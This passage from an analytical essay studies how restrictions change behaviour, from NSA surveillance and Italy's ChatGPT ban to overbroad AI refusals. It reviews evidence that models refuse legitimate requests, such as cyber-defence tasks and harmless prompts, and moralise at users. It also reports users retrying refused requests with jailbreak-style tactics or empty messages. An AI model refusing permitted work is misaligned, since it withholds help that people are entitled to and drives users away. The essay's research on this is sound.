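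Alex Marthews and Catherine Tucker used a better comparison group in *Government Surveillance and Internet Search Behavior* (2015). They tracked 282 search terms through 2013 in the United States and ten of its trading partners. The terms came from the same Homeland Security list, a list of embarrassing topics, and Google's most popular searches of the year. Nearly 6,000 online workers each rated how likely one term was to get someone into trouble with the government, a friend, an employer or their family. Marthews and Tucker then compared how searches for the risky and safe terms changed over the same weeks, allowing for each term's usual popularity.

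Searches for terms with an above-average risk of trouble with the government fell by about two points relative to searches for the other terms, on an index that averaged 13. The paper describes this as a fall of roughly 10%, although two points out of 13 would be nearer 15%. The drop was larger in the United States, at 3.3 points. Tucker had given a smaller US estimate of about 5% for an earlier version of the work, in a note that Wittes published in *Catherine Tucker on Google Trends and NSA Surveillance* (2014). The researchers' own estimates therefore leave the size of the effect uncertain. StatsChat's *Who's afraid of the NSA?* (2014) called it "a wild exaggeration" to say that Americans had stopped searching for forbidden words, though it accepted that there had been a small but definite change.

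People outside the United States, but not US users, also searched less for terms that might get them into trouble with a friend. Tucker gave "eating disorder" as an example. The NSA presumably had no interest in such searches, so these users seem to have become more careful about private matters in general.

Marthews and Tucker repeated the analysis with the same June date in 2012 and found no fall, so the time of year can't explain the result. The US drop was also about as large when they used only the five weeks on either side of the leaks. The main weakness is that Google Trends reports a scaled share of all searches, not counts, so a term can decline on the index just because other searches grew.

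Few of the missing searches can have gone to more private tools. DuckDuckGo, a search engine that advertises its privacy, grew after the leaks but still had only 0.4% of Google's traffic at the end of 2013. In *Privacy Behaviors After Snowden*, Sören Preibusch found little growth in other protective tools. US use of Tor, which hides a user's location, rose by at most 10%, and only in the third to fifth weeks after the leaks. Searches for "privacy" on Microsoft's Bing rose by at most 0.003 percentage points in the first week, compared with 1.5 points for searches about the British royal baby on the day of his birth that July.

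Preibusch concluded that the leaks had a small and short-lived effect, which holds for what he measured, interest in privacy and steps to protect it. Someone who stops reading about dirty bombs may show neither, so the falls in Wikipedia reading and Google searches could still be real. In a survey by the Pew Research Center (2015), 17% of US adults who knew of the surveillance programmes said they had changed how they used search engines at least "somewhat". Self-reports are unreliable, but that share is compatible with a modest fall in sensitive searches and no large move to new privacy tools.

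### Italy's ChatGPT ban

On April 1, 2023, Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT, citing privacy concerns. Users had no reason to fear punishment, but they suddenly lost access for about four weeks. In *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023), David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky measured the ban's effect on programmers by comparing the output of more than 8,000 GitHub users in Italy and other European countries. Their method, *difference-in-differences*, subtracts the change in the other countries from the change in Italy, so that events affecting everyone cancel out.

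Italian developers' output fell by around 50% in the first two working days of the block and then recovered. Italians also turned to tools for getting around it, such as Tor and *virtual private networks* (VPNs), which route traffic through another country so that the user appears to be there. Kreitmeir and Raschky concluded that people adapt quickly to a block but lose working time while doing so.

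The size of that early fall is doubtful. Kreitmeir and Raschky's later paper, *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024), studied more than 36,000 GitHub users and separated them by experience. Less experienced developers briefly produced more and better code during the ban, while experienced developers got less done on routine tasks. *Beyond Code* (2025) estimated that productivity in Italy fell by 8.7% immediately after the ban. These estimates use different samples and measures, but if the ban had halved everyone's output, the effect would probably have been clearer in all of them. The early fall was also measured over only two days of GitHub activity. GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant that ran on OpenAI's technology, kept working throughout the ban, so many developers had a substitute.

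Workarounds also complicate the estimates. *Beyond Code* reports that Google searches for "VPN" in Italy rose during the ban and returned to their earlier level once it ended, although searches can't show which developers used one. If some did, the average fall understates the effect on those who lost access to ChatGPT. For example, if a third of developers got around the ban and lost nothing, an average fall of 8.7% would mean a fall of about 13% among the others.

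### When a block teaches people to get around it

China's block on Instagram, imposed in September 2014 during pro-democracy protests in Hong Kong, had a more lasting effect. William Hobbs and Margaret Roberts studied the response in *How Sudden Censorship Can Increase Access to Information* (2018), using records of millions of social media users' actions before and after the block. The block led millions of people to acquire VPNs. A VPN that gives access to Instagram also gives access to the other sites China's firewall blocks, and many of the new VPN users joined Twitter and Facebook, which the government had blocked years earlier. People who had shown little interest in politics began reading blocked political pages on Wikipedia and following Chinese activists.

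Hobbs and Roberts argue that the suddenness of the block was crucial, because people will make an effort to get back a site they used yesterday but don't miss one they have never used. The timing weakens this argument, since the protests gave people another reason to install a VPN and read about politics. The result also applies best to users who were attached to the service and able to set up a VPN. Others may have just lost touch with friends abroad, and a study of people who got past the firewall would provide little evidence about them.

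### Age checks on pornography sites

A more recent test comes from US laws that require pornography sites to check that visitors are adults, for example by asking for an identity document. According to *Adequately Tailoring Age Verification Regulations* (2026), 25 states had such laws in force in January 2026, and the Supreme Court had upheld one by six votes to three in June 2025. The checks are inconvenient, and adults may fear that a record of their lawful viewing will be exposed. In most of these states, Pornhub blocked all local visitors to avoid the checks, so adults there also lost access to the site.

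*Do Age-Verification Bills Change Search Behavior?* (Lang et al., 2025) compared Google searches in states that passed age-verification laws with a weighted mix of other states that had matched their earlier search trends. Searches for Pornhub fell by about half. Searches for XVideos, the largest site that ignored the laws, rose by nearly half, and searches for VPNs rose by about a quarter. These percentages start from different bases, so we can't use them to work out how many people moved. Searches also reflect visits imperfectly, since regular users can type an address directly. Still, the pattern looks much more like people switching sites or getting around the restrictions than giving up.

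Visitors can easily avoid age checks on adult sites by using a VPN. For *X-rated Compliance Theater* (2026), which tested these checks in Europe, researchers connected to 154 sites through two commercial VPNs, set to countries that do not require age checks. One site blocked both VPNs, two checked ages regardless of the visitor's apparent location, and the other 151 let the researchers in. The test shows that this workaround is available, but it did not measure how many people use it.

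Such easy evasion can lead to further restrictions. *Assessing Age Assurance Technologies* (2026) notes that lawmakers in some places are already discussing bans on VPNs. These bans would also affect people who have never visited a pornography site, because many companies' employees need VPNs to reach their work systems.

### Security rules for dangerous pathogens

Scientists who work with dangerous pathogens can't avoid the rules so easily. The United States keeps a list of *select agents*, which are pathogens and toxins that could serve as weapons, such as the anthrax bacterium and the Ebola virus. After someone mailed anthrax spores in 2001, killing five people, Congress required laboratories that hold these agents to register and the government to vet everyone who handles them. By the end of 2012, more than 13,000 people had approval.

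*Pathogen Security-Help or Hindrance?* (Morse, 2015) reviews the evidence on how the rules affected research. Morse worked at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which helps run the programme, and had co-chaired the committee behind the original 1990s regulation. The main study, by Dias and colleagues, counted how many research papers each million dollars of funding produced before and after 2002. It used *Klebsiella pneumoniae*, a bacterium not on the list, as a control.

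| Organism | Papers per $1 million before 2002 | After 2002 | Increase in cost per paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthrax bacterium | 17 | 3 | 5.7 times |
| Ebola virus | 14 | 6 | 2.3 times |
| *Klebsiella pneumoniae* | 26 | 17 | 1.5 times |

Research also became more expensive in the control, where the rules did not apply. Dividing the cost increases for anthrax and Ebola research by the control's increase leaves rises of about 3.7 times and 1.5 times. The Scientist's *Biosecurity laws hobble research* led with the fall in anthrax papers from 17 to 3, the most dramatic way to present the result.

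The rules can't be the whole explanation. Funding for this research rose sharply after the 2001 attacks, and such a sudden increase may well produce fewer papers per dollar under any rules. Morse adds that the study did not account for changes in the kind of research, such as costly animal experiments in high-security laboratories. Anthrax and Ebola also faced essentially the same regulations, yet the cost rose much more for anthrax. This may be because Ebola laboratories already had very tight security, so the new rules changed less for them.

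After the rules took effect, the number of papers published each year rose markedly and new scientists entered the field, though many did not stay. International collaboration declined in anthrax research but not in Ebola research. Most of the researchers Dias and colleagues interviewed saw more collaboration overall, but said paperwork and limits on shipping organisms had made it slower. In an earlier survey, about 40% of select-agent researchers said they had spent research funds on required security upgrades.

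The rules caused some fear as well as friction. A few prominent scientists said they would abandon select-agent work rather than comply. In a later survey, 93.4% of investigators agreed that the government should regulate these agents, but many worried that an accidental violation would damage their careers, a fear similar to the one Schauer described. The 93.4% may be too high, because a survey of current investigators is likely to miss those who left over the rules.

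### Fear, friction and loss of access

Sorting the cases by cause helps explain why some responses faded in days and others lasted for years.

| Case | Main cause | Response | How long it lasted |
|---|---|---|---|
| NSA leaks | Fear of being watched | Modest fall in sensitive reading and searches | At least 14 months on Wikipedia, if the trend is real |
| Italy's ChatGPT ban | Loss of access | Brief disruption, then workarounds | Days or weeks |
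| China's Instagram block | Loss of access | VPN use and visits to other banned sites | Continued after the first shock |
| Age-verification laws | Friction, fear of exposure and some loss of access | Searches moved to other sites and VPNs | Not yet clear |
| Select-agent rules | Friction, with some fear | Slower and probably costlier work, with some departures | Years |

Only some of the conditions for fear apply to AI users. Their conversation logs are usually tied to a named account, and a question to a model often reveals more than a visit to a Wikipedia page. But no single event has made all users aware of this at once, as the Snowden leaks did. Any caution has probably grown slowly and unevenly, which would make it much harder to detect. The leaks also changed behaviour only modestly on average, so these studies are not strong enough evidence to predict that refusals will frighten most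 users into silence.

Overbroad refusals also differ from blocked services in some ways. Italian developers and Instagram users lost a whole service on a known date, and a VPN restored their access. An overbroad refusal withholds one answer while the rest of the tool keeps working. A VPN usually doesn't help, because the filter examines the request, not the user's location. The user has to reword the question or take it to another model. Someone who is refused once a month has little reason to set up an alternative. When Anthropic blocked almost all biology questions at Fable 5's launch, biologists were in much the same position as the Italian developers, so a fast response is more likely in that case.

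Pathogen researchers are the best comparison for specialists who need a particular AI model and have no equal substitute. They mostly carried on under the new rules and accepted the delays. But a surge of government money helped them pay for compliance, and a small laboratory or freelance programmer dealing with an AI filter will not have that help.

How long the effects last may depend on how users responded to the restriction. In Italy, searches for VPNs fell back as soon as ChatGPT returned. In China, people who had installed a VPN could also use it to open many other sites, and did. If a provider repairs an overbroad filter, users who put up with it should return to their old habits quickly, while those who set up an alternative have less reason to. Users who became cautious and stopped asking may take longest to come back, since they are the least likely to notice the repair.

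## Giving up, and requests never sent

Researchers can directly measure when users give up after a refusal, because chat logs show that the conversation ends there. Most of the evidence on questions that users never send comes from surveys about privacy.

### A natural experiment in chat logs

Comparing users whose requests a model refused with users whose requests it answered is a misleading way to measure the harm refusals do. Models refuse risky requests more often, and people who send risky requests are less likely to continue whatever the reply. A provider could solve this problem by refusing at random, but it would then have to answer some requests it considers dangerous. Companies that build products on another firm's model usually can't run this experiment, because they can't control when the model refuses.

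Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, got around this problem by using the fact that a language model chooses its words partly at random. The model may refuse a prompt in one conversation and answer the same prompt in another, so whether a user gets a refusal is partly luck. Comparing users who were refused by chance with those who weren't shows the effect of the refusal itself.

The data came from two public collections of conversations. LMSYS-Chat-1M comes from a 2023 research demo where visitors could try different models. WildChat comes from a free chatbot that ran on OpenAI's models, and Kireyev used its conversations from 2023 to 2025. Kireyev kept only prompts that OpenAI's moderation tool scored as at least slightly risky, because most refusals occur there. An AI judge marked whether the model's first reply was a refusal, and Kireyev measured whether the user then sent another message.

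Kireyev matched some near-identical prompts directly, but the main estimates use every conversation and adjust for the prompt's content and risk score. For each conversation, one statistical model predicts *m*, the chance that the user would continue after an answer. Another predicts *e*, the chance of a refusal. *Y* is 1 if the user did continue and 0 if not. The effect of a refusal is then

*effect* = [sum of (*Y* − *m*) over refused conversations − sum of (*Y* − *m*)·*e*/(1 − *e*) over answered conversations] / *number of refused conversations*

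The first sum compares what refused users did with what they would probably have done after an answer. The second sum corrects errors in that prediction. If users who got answers also continued less often than predicted, the second sum shrinks the estimated harm. The factor *e*/(1 − *e*) gives more weight to answered prompts that the model was likely to refuse, since these are most similar to the refused ones.

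One prompt in the data asked for the synopsis of a cartoon episode in which a character from Disney's *Encanto* hypnotises her cousin into acting like a dog. It appeared in ten conversations with a version of GPT-4, which refused nine times and answered once. Kireyev shows how one of the refusals enters the calculation of the average effect. The refused user had a predicted 29.3% chance of continuing after an answer but left, which adds −0.293 to the total. The user who got an answer had a predicted 37.1% chance of continuing and also left. With a weight of about 0.99, that adds +0.367, so this pair slightly reduces the estimated harm. Over all 5,943 refused conversations with that model, refusal lowered the chance of continuing by an estimated average of 13.4 percentage points.

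The example also shows that the adjustment is approximate. The statistical model estimated the chance of a refusal at about 50% for one of these conversations and 56% for the other, but GPT-4 refused the prompt nine times out of ten.

### How many users leave

Kireyev made 19 estimates and treated 13 as precise enough to report in the main results. Those 13 cover 11 models, because GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini each appear twice, once with a general sample of WildChat users and once with a sample that contains extra risky prompts.

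| Model | Change in share of users who continue (points) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | −17.4 | −28.3 to −6.5 |
| GPT-4 Turbo (November 2023) | −13.4 | −19.7 to −7.1 |
| Vicuna-33b | −11.9 | −16.0 to −7.7 |
| GPT-4 Turbo (January 2024) | −9.8 | −14.8 to −4.9 |
| GPT-4o, general sample | −7.6 | −12.6 to −2.7 |
| Vicuna-13b | −7.1 | −12.7 to −1.4 |
| GPT-4o, risky sample | −2.9 | −4.4 to −1.5 |
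| GPT-4o-mini, risky sample | −4.9 | −11.5 to +1.8 |
| Koala-13b | −3.1 | −6.4 to +0.2 |
| GPT-4o-mini, general sample | −1.0 | −2.4 to +0.4 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | −0.2 | −0.7 to +0.3 |
| Llama-13b (no chat training) | +0.3 | −1.2 to +1.8 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | +8.2 | −5.9 to +22.2 |

The first seven rows show clear losses. When the first GPT-4 refused, about 17 of every 100 conversations ended that would otherwise have continued. For GPT-4o's risky sample the figure was only about 3, but few of those users would have sent a second message anyway. Kireyev's error analysis implies that about 10% of them would have continued after an answer and about 7% did after a refusal, so refusals drove away 29% of the users who would have stayed. Across the seven rows, that share ranges from 24% to 51%.

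The other six results differ in precision. For GPT-4.1-mini and the untuned Llama, the intervals are narrow enough to rule out a large effect. The interval for GPT-3.5 Turbo runs from a 6-point decrease to a 22-point increase. Kireyev attributes its positive estimate to users who kept retrying what the model had refused. The interval can be this wide because Kireyev chose the 13 estimates before accounting for people who appear many times in the data. For GPT-4 Turbo (November 2023), 93% of conversations came from repeat users, and these provide less independent evidence than the same number of conversations from different people.

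Adjusting for the prompt matters a lot for some models. With Koala-13b, users who were refused were 21 points less likely to continue than other users, but after adjustment the gap was only 3 points and could be due to chance. A company that compared refused and answered users in its own logs without adjusting for the prompt could therefore overestimate the effect of its refusals several times over.

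The losses for successive GPT-4 versions fall from 17.4 to 13.4 to 9.8 points, but the intervals overlap too much to establish that refusals became less off-putting, and each version served different users in different months. When Kireyev repeated the analysis with a second AI judge, six of the seven clear losses remained significant; the exception was Vicuna-13b.

### What the logs leave out

These results are hard to apply to current products. The newest model with a clear loss is GPT-4o from August 2024, and users of research demos and free test sites tend to be enthusiasts. The estimates also combine the effects of overbroad and warranted refusals, because some prompts, like the cartoon synopsis, are harmless, while others ask for insults or try to break the model's rules.

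A bigger problem is that some people who seem to have given up had probably just opened a new chat. In one of Kireyev's examples, apparently the same user asked GPT-4 Turbo the same yes-or-no question in two conversations in the same month. The user abandoned the conversation in which the model refused and continued the one in which it answered. The study counts the abandoned conversation as a loss even though this person got an answer. Such cases may be common, since in roughly 80% of the matched pairs in the three largest WildChat samples, both conversations came from the same user.

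The study also can't show whether users return the next day. Kireyev cites an earlier study of a banking chatbot by Chi-Hsun Li and colleagues, in which about 45% of long-term departures came after a single failed exchange and 90% came after three or fewer. Those figures alone don't show that the failures drove customers away, because customers who stayed may have had just as many.

The method works worst where refusals are most consistent. Llama-2-13b-chat refused 68% of its risky prompts, often so predictably that Kireyev had few comparable answered conversations. The resulting estimate, a loss of 24.5 points, was too imprecise to include. A filter that blocks a whole subject, as Anthropic's did with biology at Fable 5's launch, would leave almost no users who got answers to compare with those who were refused.

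### How refusals feel to users

Votes and ratings show more clearly than the logs how much people dislike refusals. *LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction* (Pasch, 2025) analysed nearly 50,000 votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where users see two models' answers to the same prompt and choose the better one. Pasch labelled 3,500 responses by hand and used them to train a classifier that separates refusals on ethical grounds from those made for technical reasons, such as having no access to live data.

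| Type of response | Share of comparisons won | Share won against a normal answer |
|---|---|---|
| Normal answer | 36% | – |
| Technical refusal | 16% | 13% |
| Ethical refusal | 8% | 4% |

Normal answers win less than half the time because voters can also declare a tie. Pasch had considered that users might either respect an ethical refusal as a sign of responsibility or resent it as a judgement on their motives. The votes fit the second possibility better, though the two kinds of refusal also answer different prompts. Voters were more forgiving when the prompt was highly sensitive, such as one about something illegal, and when the refusal was detailed and addressed the request.

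The votes probably exaggerate how unhappy a refusal makes people in ordinary use. An Arena user usually sees the refusal next to another model's answer, which makes the refusal look unnecessary. Most chatbot users see only the refusal and can't tell whether another model would have helped.

*When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (Nahar, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested reactions to refusals over a longer session. The researchers showed 599 Americans 18 questions on subjects such as health and law, with a mixture of correct answers, false answers and refusals. Participants saw either no refusals, two or four. Half of those who saw refusals also got a short reason, such as that the system had found conflicting information.

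Participants liked correct answers best, false answers next and refusals least, even though they rated the false answers less accurate than the correct ones. On a scale from 1 to 5, satisfaction with an unexplained refusal averaged about 1.2. Giving a reason raised the average to 1.9 for people who saw two refusals but made no clear difference for those who saw four. Providers therefore can't rely on explanations to make frequent refusals acceptable.

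Participants' overall opinion of the system, which included whether they intended to use it again, was about the same whether it refused zero, two or four times. Only people who strongly disliked uncertainty preferred the system that never refused. This counts against the idea that a few refusals drive most users away. But in this experiment the system refused only by saying it didn't know, and the participants were paid to read questions someone else had chosen. Someone who is refused help with their own medical question has more to lose and may also feel accused.

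Safety refusals often contain a judgement of the user. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, sent 200 harmful prompts to 16 models and classified the reasons given for refusing. In 70% of refusals, the stated reason was that the request was harmful, illegal or otherwise wrong. Another 23% gave no reason, 6% cited the provider's rules and 1% cited a lack of ability. The models almost never hedged their refusals. OpenAI and Anthropic models from early 2024 apologised in more than 90% of their refusals, compared with at most 4% for those from early 2026.

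Condemning a request for help with a violent crime is reasonable, and all the prompts in this study were meant to be harmful. Li and colleagues did not test users or examine wrongful refusals. But if a model refuses a harmless request in the same language, the refusal implies that the question was improper, which gives an innocent person more reason to avoid the subject in future than a technical limit would. Even for prompts about suicide and self-harm, about 40% of refusals described the request as wrong, which could discourage people in distress from asking again.

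### Worried users who ask anyway

The logs and experiments include only people who asked something. Pew Research Center (2026) found that about half of US adults use AI chatbots, so the other half don't appear in chat logs. Many of them presumably have no interest in the technology, but some may have decided that their questions are too private. Surveys of users find that this worry is common but often doesn't stop people.

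*Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots* (2025), by Tran, Lu and colleagues, surveyed 300 American ChatGPT users. Of these, 82% considered conversations with chatbots sensitive or highly sensitive, and respondents on average doubted that their own would stay private. Yet 47% had discussed their health with ChatGPT, 35% their finances and 13% legal matters. Respondents may also have underreported awkward subjects. They reported much less sexual role-play, for example, than studies of actual chats cited in the paper had found.

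Southern Maryland Chronicle's *A New Survey Highlights Risks of Using AI for Legal Advice* (2025) reports that, of 1,000 chatbot users polled by the law firm Kolmogorov Law, 65% worried about courts using their chats, while 56% had asked a chatbot for legal advice and 34% had shared confidential information. Courts have given users some reason to worry. Cleary Gottlieb's *Courts Grapple with Privilege Implications of AI* describes a case in which a defendant had consulted Claude on his own initiative. The judge suggested that attorney-client privilege, which keeps a client's conversations with a lawyer confidential, might have covered the chats if the defendant's lawyer had told him to use the tool.

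People disclose so much partly because they don't know about the risk. In the Kolmogorov poll, half of the users didn't know that a court could obtain their chats. In DuckDuckGo's *Survey* of 1,944 US adults in June 2026, only 25% knew. People might therefore become more cautious as the risk becomes better known. In the Kolmogorov poll, 51% said that knowing a court could obtain their chats would make them much more likely to see a human lawyer. However, they were predicting their own behaviour, and they were answering a law firm that would benefit if the prediction came true. DuckDuckGo also has a commercial interest in the subject, since it markets itself as a private way to use AI.

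Other people know the risk and accept it because they have no good alternative. Vyas (2026), in *Confidentiality of AI Conversations*, points out that people who represent themselves in court may consult ChatGPT because they can't afford a lawyer, even if the other side could demand the conversation. In the earlier decision model, their best alternative is worth very little, so asking is rational despite a real chance of a penalty.

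Asking a chatbot an embarrassing question can also be more comfortable than asking a person. About a third of the AI users in DuckDuckGo's survey had told a chatbot something they kept from a friend, parent, colleague, doctor or therapist. One respondent quoted in Imagining the Digital Future's *From the 2026 survey* (2026) found it easier to ask about worries over relationships and family "without feeling judged". Users would lose this advantage if a chatbot refused and called their request wrong, so such refusals may do the most harm to people who came to avoid being judged.

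Worry changes what some users type. Gumusel, Yan and Otenen surveyed 267 American users for *From Awareness to Practice* (2026), recruiting them partly through social media and acquaintances. These users were reluctant to share social security and credit card numbers but more willing to share their tastes and preferences. Leaving out a card number is sensible, and the model can usually answer without it. The surveys would be stronger evidence of a chilling effect if they showed people deciding not to ask a question at all.

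EFF, a digital-rights group, argues that people would hold back from using AI systems if their chats had no privacy protection, and gives the example of asking how to get abortion pills. This is plausible, but EFF offers no measurement of the effect. The survey results suggest that any such effect is at most partial among current users, many of whom already doubt that their chats are private.

Fearing exposure is different from expecting a refusal. A user who worries about a subpoena may avoid a question that the model would answer, and making the model refuse less would not help. The closest evidence on expected refusals comes from *Privacy and Safety Experiences and Concerns of U.S. Women Using Generative AI* (2026). Women who used chatbots for information on sexual and reproductive health feared that the systems might censor answers about abortion and contraception in some states. They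 used and trusted the chatbots anyway, and sometimes preferred them to health professionals. The study recruited women who already used chatbots this way, so it can't show how many others avoided them because of the same fear.

### Why refusal counts miss unsent questions

An example shows how a refusal rate can fall because users hold back. Suppose users want to ask 1,000 questions, 100 of them sensitive. The system refuses 1% of the ordinary questions and half of the sensitive ones. The table compares what happens if the provider improves its filter with what happens if users stop sending half of their sensitive questions.

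| | At first | Better filter | Users hold back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitive questions sent | 100 | 100 | 50 |
| Sensitive questions refused | 50 | 27 | 25 |
| All refusals | 59 | 36 | 34 |
| Refusal rate | 5.9% | 3.6% | 3.6% |
| Answers received | 941 | 964 | 916 |

The refusal rate falls to 3.6% in both cases, but users get 23 more answers than before with the better filter and 25 fewer when they hold back requests. The provider would struggle to notice the difference in total requests (1,000 against 950), because the total on a real service changes all the time for other reasons. Complaints would probably fall in both cases too.

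Kireyev's method also misses requests that were never sent, because it starts from messages users have sent. Someone who was refused three times last month and now avoids the subject is in neither the refused nor the answered group.

### A study that could find them

To detect unsent questions, researchers need to know what people wanted to ask before they decided whether to ask it. They could recruit people whose work raises sensitive but legitimate questions, such as nurses, and have them write each question in a private diary before opening the AI model. In the first week, a randomly chosen half of the participants would use a version that refuses some harmless questions. From the second week, everyone would use the same version, without these extra refusals.

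Both groups would then have the same filter, so if the first group sent fewer of the questions in their diaries, it would be because they had learned to expect refusals. The diary might encourage people to ask more than usual, but it would do so in both groups. A third group could receive no extra refusals and instead read a notice that courts can obtain chats. This would separate the effect of fearing exposure from the effect of expecting refusal.

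At the end, participants would mark whether they had sent each question, toned it down, taken it elsewhere or dropped it. *Supporting Informed Self-Disclosure* (2026) used a similar scale to classify how participants thought a fictional Reddit user would react to a warning that her post could identify her. The reactions ranged from editing the post to not posting or leaving the site. In 80 cases, participants thought she would rewrite the risky details. Penney's theory of conformity predicts the same kind of mild change, which a study that counted only silence would miss.

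Such an experiment would have to be fairly large. Suppose participants normally send 60% of the questions they write down, and earlier refusals reduce this to 55%. With ten questions per person and a moderate correlation (0.2) among each person's choices, the researchers would need about 430 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

A provider could run an easier version with its existing logs by extending Kireyev's comparison from the next message to the next few months. It would find users who sent nearly the same prompt, some of whom were refused by chance, and count the sensitive questions each account sent afterwards. If the refused users sent fewer, that would be evidence of a lasting effect, but the provider would still need to ask them whether they had dropped the questions or taken them to another model. The comparison would also miss people who never tried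 because they had heard about refusals from someone else.

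## Rewording, explaining and retrying

Many users try again in the same conversation after a refusal. They may repeat the request, reword it or explain why they need the answer. A *workaround* is a change of wording, context or procedure that gets the refused task done on the same tool. It reduces the burden of the refusal on the user, but if enough people use it, it can make the provider's filter less accurate.

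### What users send after a refusal

Kireyev, who compared similar prompts to measure how many users leave after a refusal, also looked at what the users who stayed sent next. An AI judge sorted about 3,000 messages that followed a refusal and 2,000 that followed an answer. The percentages below exclude empty messages.

| Next message | After a refusal, all models | After an answer, all models | After a refusal, GPT-3.5 Turbo |
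|---|---|---|---|
| Repeats, rewords or refines the request | 58.3% | 82.8% | 60.8% |
| Escalates or uses jailbreak-style tactics | 19.5% | 6.5% | 17.3% |
| Starts a new topic | 9.8% | 7.8% | 8.2% |
| Complains | 8.1% | 1.0% | 10.7% |
| Anything else | 4.3% | 1.9% | 3.0% |

In the GPT-3.5 Turbo group, 78% of messages after a refusal repeated or escalated the request. Most people also follow up on an answer, so this figure alone doesn't show that refusals make users unusually persistent. But complaints and jailbreak-style tactics are more common after refusals. In this group, such tactics appeared in 17.3% of messages after a refusal and 4.6% after an answer.

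Refusals may not have caused all of that difference. Kireyev did not match the prompts for this comparison, and models refuse risky prompts more often, so more of the refused users may have been testing the model from the start. The percentage could also rise because other users left, making persistent users a larger share of those remaining. But even if half the ordinary users left and every persistent one stayed, the share for all models would rise from 6.5% to about 12%, well short of 19.5%.

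The logs also can't show whether a determined user has a legitimate request or is probing the filter. A novelist might ask the model to play a character after it refuses to write a violent scene, and someone trying to break its rules might do the same. The judge would put both in the same category.

Some users responded to a refusal by sending an empty message, which made the model reply again. In the GPT-3.5 Turbo group, 41% of all messages after a refusal were empty. In a spot check, the new reply often contained what the model had just refused. This was a 2023 model, and empty messages were rare in the other groups. Still, users who see a refusal disappear this way have good reason to treat the next one as a matter of chance.

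Rewording can also be an ordinary way to clear up a misunderstanding. In *How Students (Really) Use ChatGPT* (2025), a student gave ChatGPT a job interview question, asking why it was qualified to be a community assistant in a residential building. ChatGPT replied that it had no personal qualifications. The student then asked how to answer the question, and got an outline followed by a sample response. Another student insulted ChatGPT and left when it couldn't see the pictures in a colouring book. Both refusals were about the model's abilities, and a safety refusal may bother users more.

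### When an explanation backfires

Participants interviewed for *Beyond the Single Turn* (2026), a study of refusals in conversations about mental health, said they felt insulted or watched when a model misread their intentions. One was discussing how alcohol affects people differently as they age, and the model treated this as a request for medical advice. Participants wanted the model to ask what they meant before shutting the conversation down.

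An explanation doesn't always help, though. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) analysed 2,390 legitimate requests from the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, where student teams defend live computer systems against professional attackers. The models, all from 2024, refused 12.2% of the requests. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused most often (19.5%), followed by GPT-4o (10.2%) and Llama-3.3-70B (6.6%).

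| Requests | Share refused |
|---|---|
| With attack vocabulary, such as "exploit" or "payload" | 30.5% |
| Without attack vocabulary | 11.2% |
| With a statement of authorisation | 21.8% |
| Without a statement of authorisation | 11.6% |
| With the statement of authorisation removed | 13.7% |
| System hardening (making a system more secure) | 43.8% |
| Malware analysis | 34.3% |
| Vulnerability assessment | 22.7% |
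| Incident response | 18.9% |
| Log analysis | 0% |

Models refused students who said they were defenders or taking part in a competition nearly twice as often as those who didn't. Campbell and colleagues suggest that these explanations may draw attention to the task's sensitivity, or that the models may have learned to distrust such claims because attackers often make them falsely.

Another possibility is that students explained themselves mainly when a task sounded dangerous. To test this, the researchers had a model rewrite the requests without the statement of authorisation, and the refusal rate fell from 21.8% to 13.7%. This suggests that the statement itself caused some of the refusals. But the researchers don't report resending the original requests unchanged. Models answer partly at random, so some refusals might have disappeared anyway. The rewrite also changed other details in the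 example the paper prints.

Some of the most striking figures come from very few requests. The refusal rate reached 50% for requests that had both attack vocabulary and a statement of authorisation, but from the published percentages this appears to be five refusals out of ten requests. Only about 120 requests contained attack vocabulary.

The labels are a bigger problem, because the researchers detected refusals by searching for set phrases. One was "potentially malicious", which a helpful answer about malware could easily contain, so some of the gap between malware analysis and log analysis may come from the labelling. They also used keywords such as "defender" and "our system" to identify statements of authorisation, so a question about Microsoft's Defender antivirus could count as a claim to be authorised.

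Three of the researchers checked 200 responses by hand and judged 35% to be refusals, while the phrase search had flagged 50%. Campbell and colleagues conclude that their published rates are upper bounds, but this doesn't follow, because the search also missed some refusals. The search and the human verdicts agreed on 80% of the responses, so the search wrongly flagged 35 of its 100 "refusals" and missed 5 among the other 100. If the same error rates hold across the whole collection, about 190 of the 291 flagged responses were real refusals and the search missed about 105 more, which would hardly change the total. The overall rate of 12.2% could therefore be about right, but comparisons between groups are less reliable than the total because about a third of the individual refusal labels would be wrong.

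Avoiding a few alarming words may not do much to prevent refusals either. Campbell and colleagues trained simple statistical models to predict which requests the AI models would refuse. A predictor that used only attack vocabulary and statements of authorisation scored 0.57, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. One that used a numerical representation of the whole request's meaning scored 0.83. The 2024 AI models seem to have reacted to how close a request was to harmful subjects in general, which a defender can't avoid.

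The study does not show whether refusals made the students worse at defending their systems. Its methods section mentions comparing each team's refusal rate with its competition score, but the paper reports no result. The paper also warns that refusals could hinder automated security agents more than people, because agents may be unable to reword a request and their standing instructions often say that they are authorised, but the researchers did not test any agents.

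Asking for something different can work much better than explaining the original request. Jordan took 265 requests that models had refused at least once, all for usable material such as instructions or code, and had them rewritten to ask for an explanation of the same topic. None came from the openly harmful test sets. The models answered 263 of the new versions on all four attempts. However, an explanation is not really a workaround for a programmer who needs working code.

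### How one refusal can lead to another

A user who tries again in the same conversation may be less likely to get an answer than on the first try. The model reads the earlier exchange along with the new message, so its own refusal can influence its next response.

*The Cold-Start Safety Gap in LLM Agents* (Sun, Liu and Weng, 2026) tested this in a side experiment on seven open-weight models. The researchers filled the conversation history with harmful requests and short refusals, then gave the model ordinary tasks such as checking an account balance or listing files. Llama-3.1-8B refused none of the ordinary tasks when the history contained no refusals, but 14.8% of them after 20 refusals. The refusal rate of the larger Llama-3.3-70B rose from 0.6% to 12.8%, while Qwen3-30B's never exceeded 1%.

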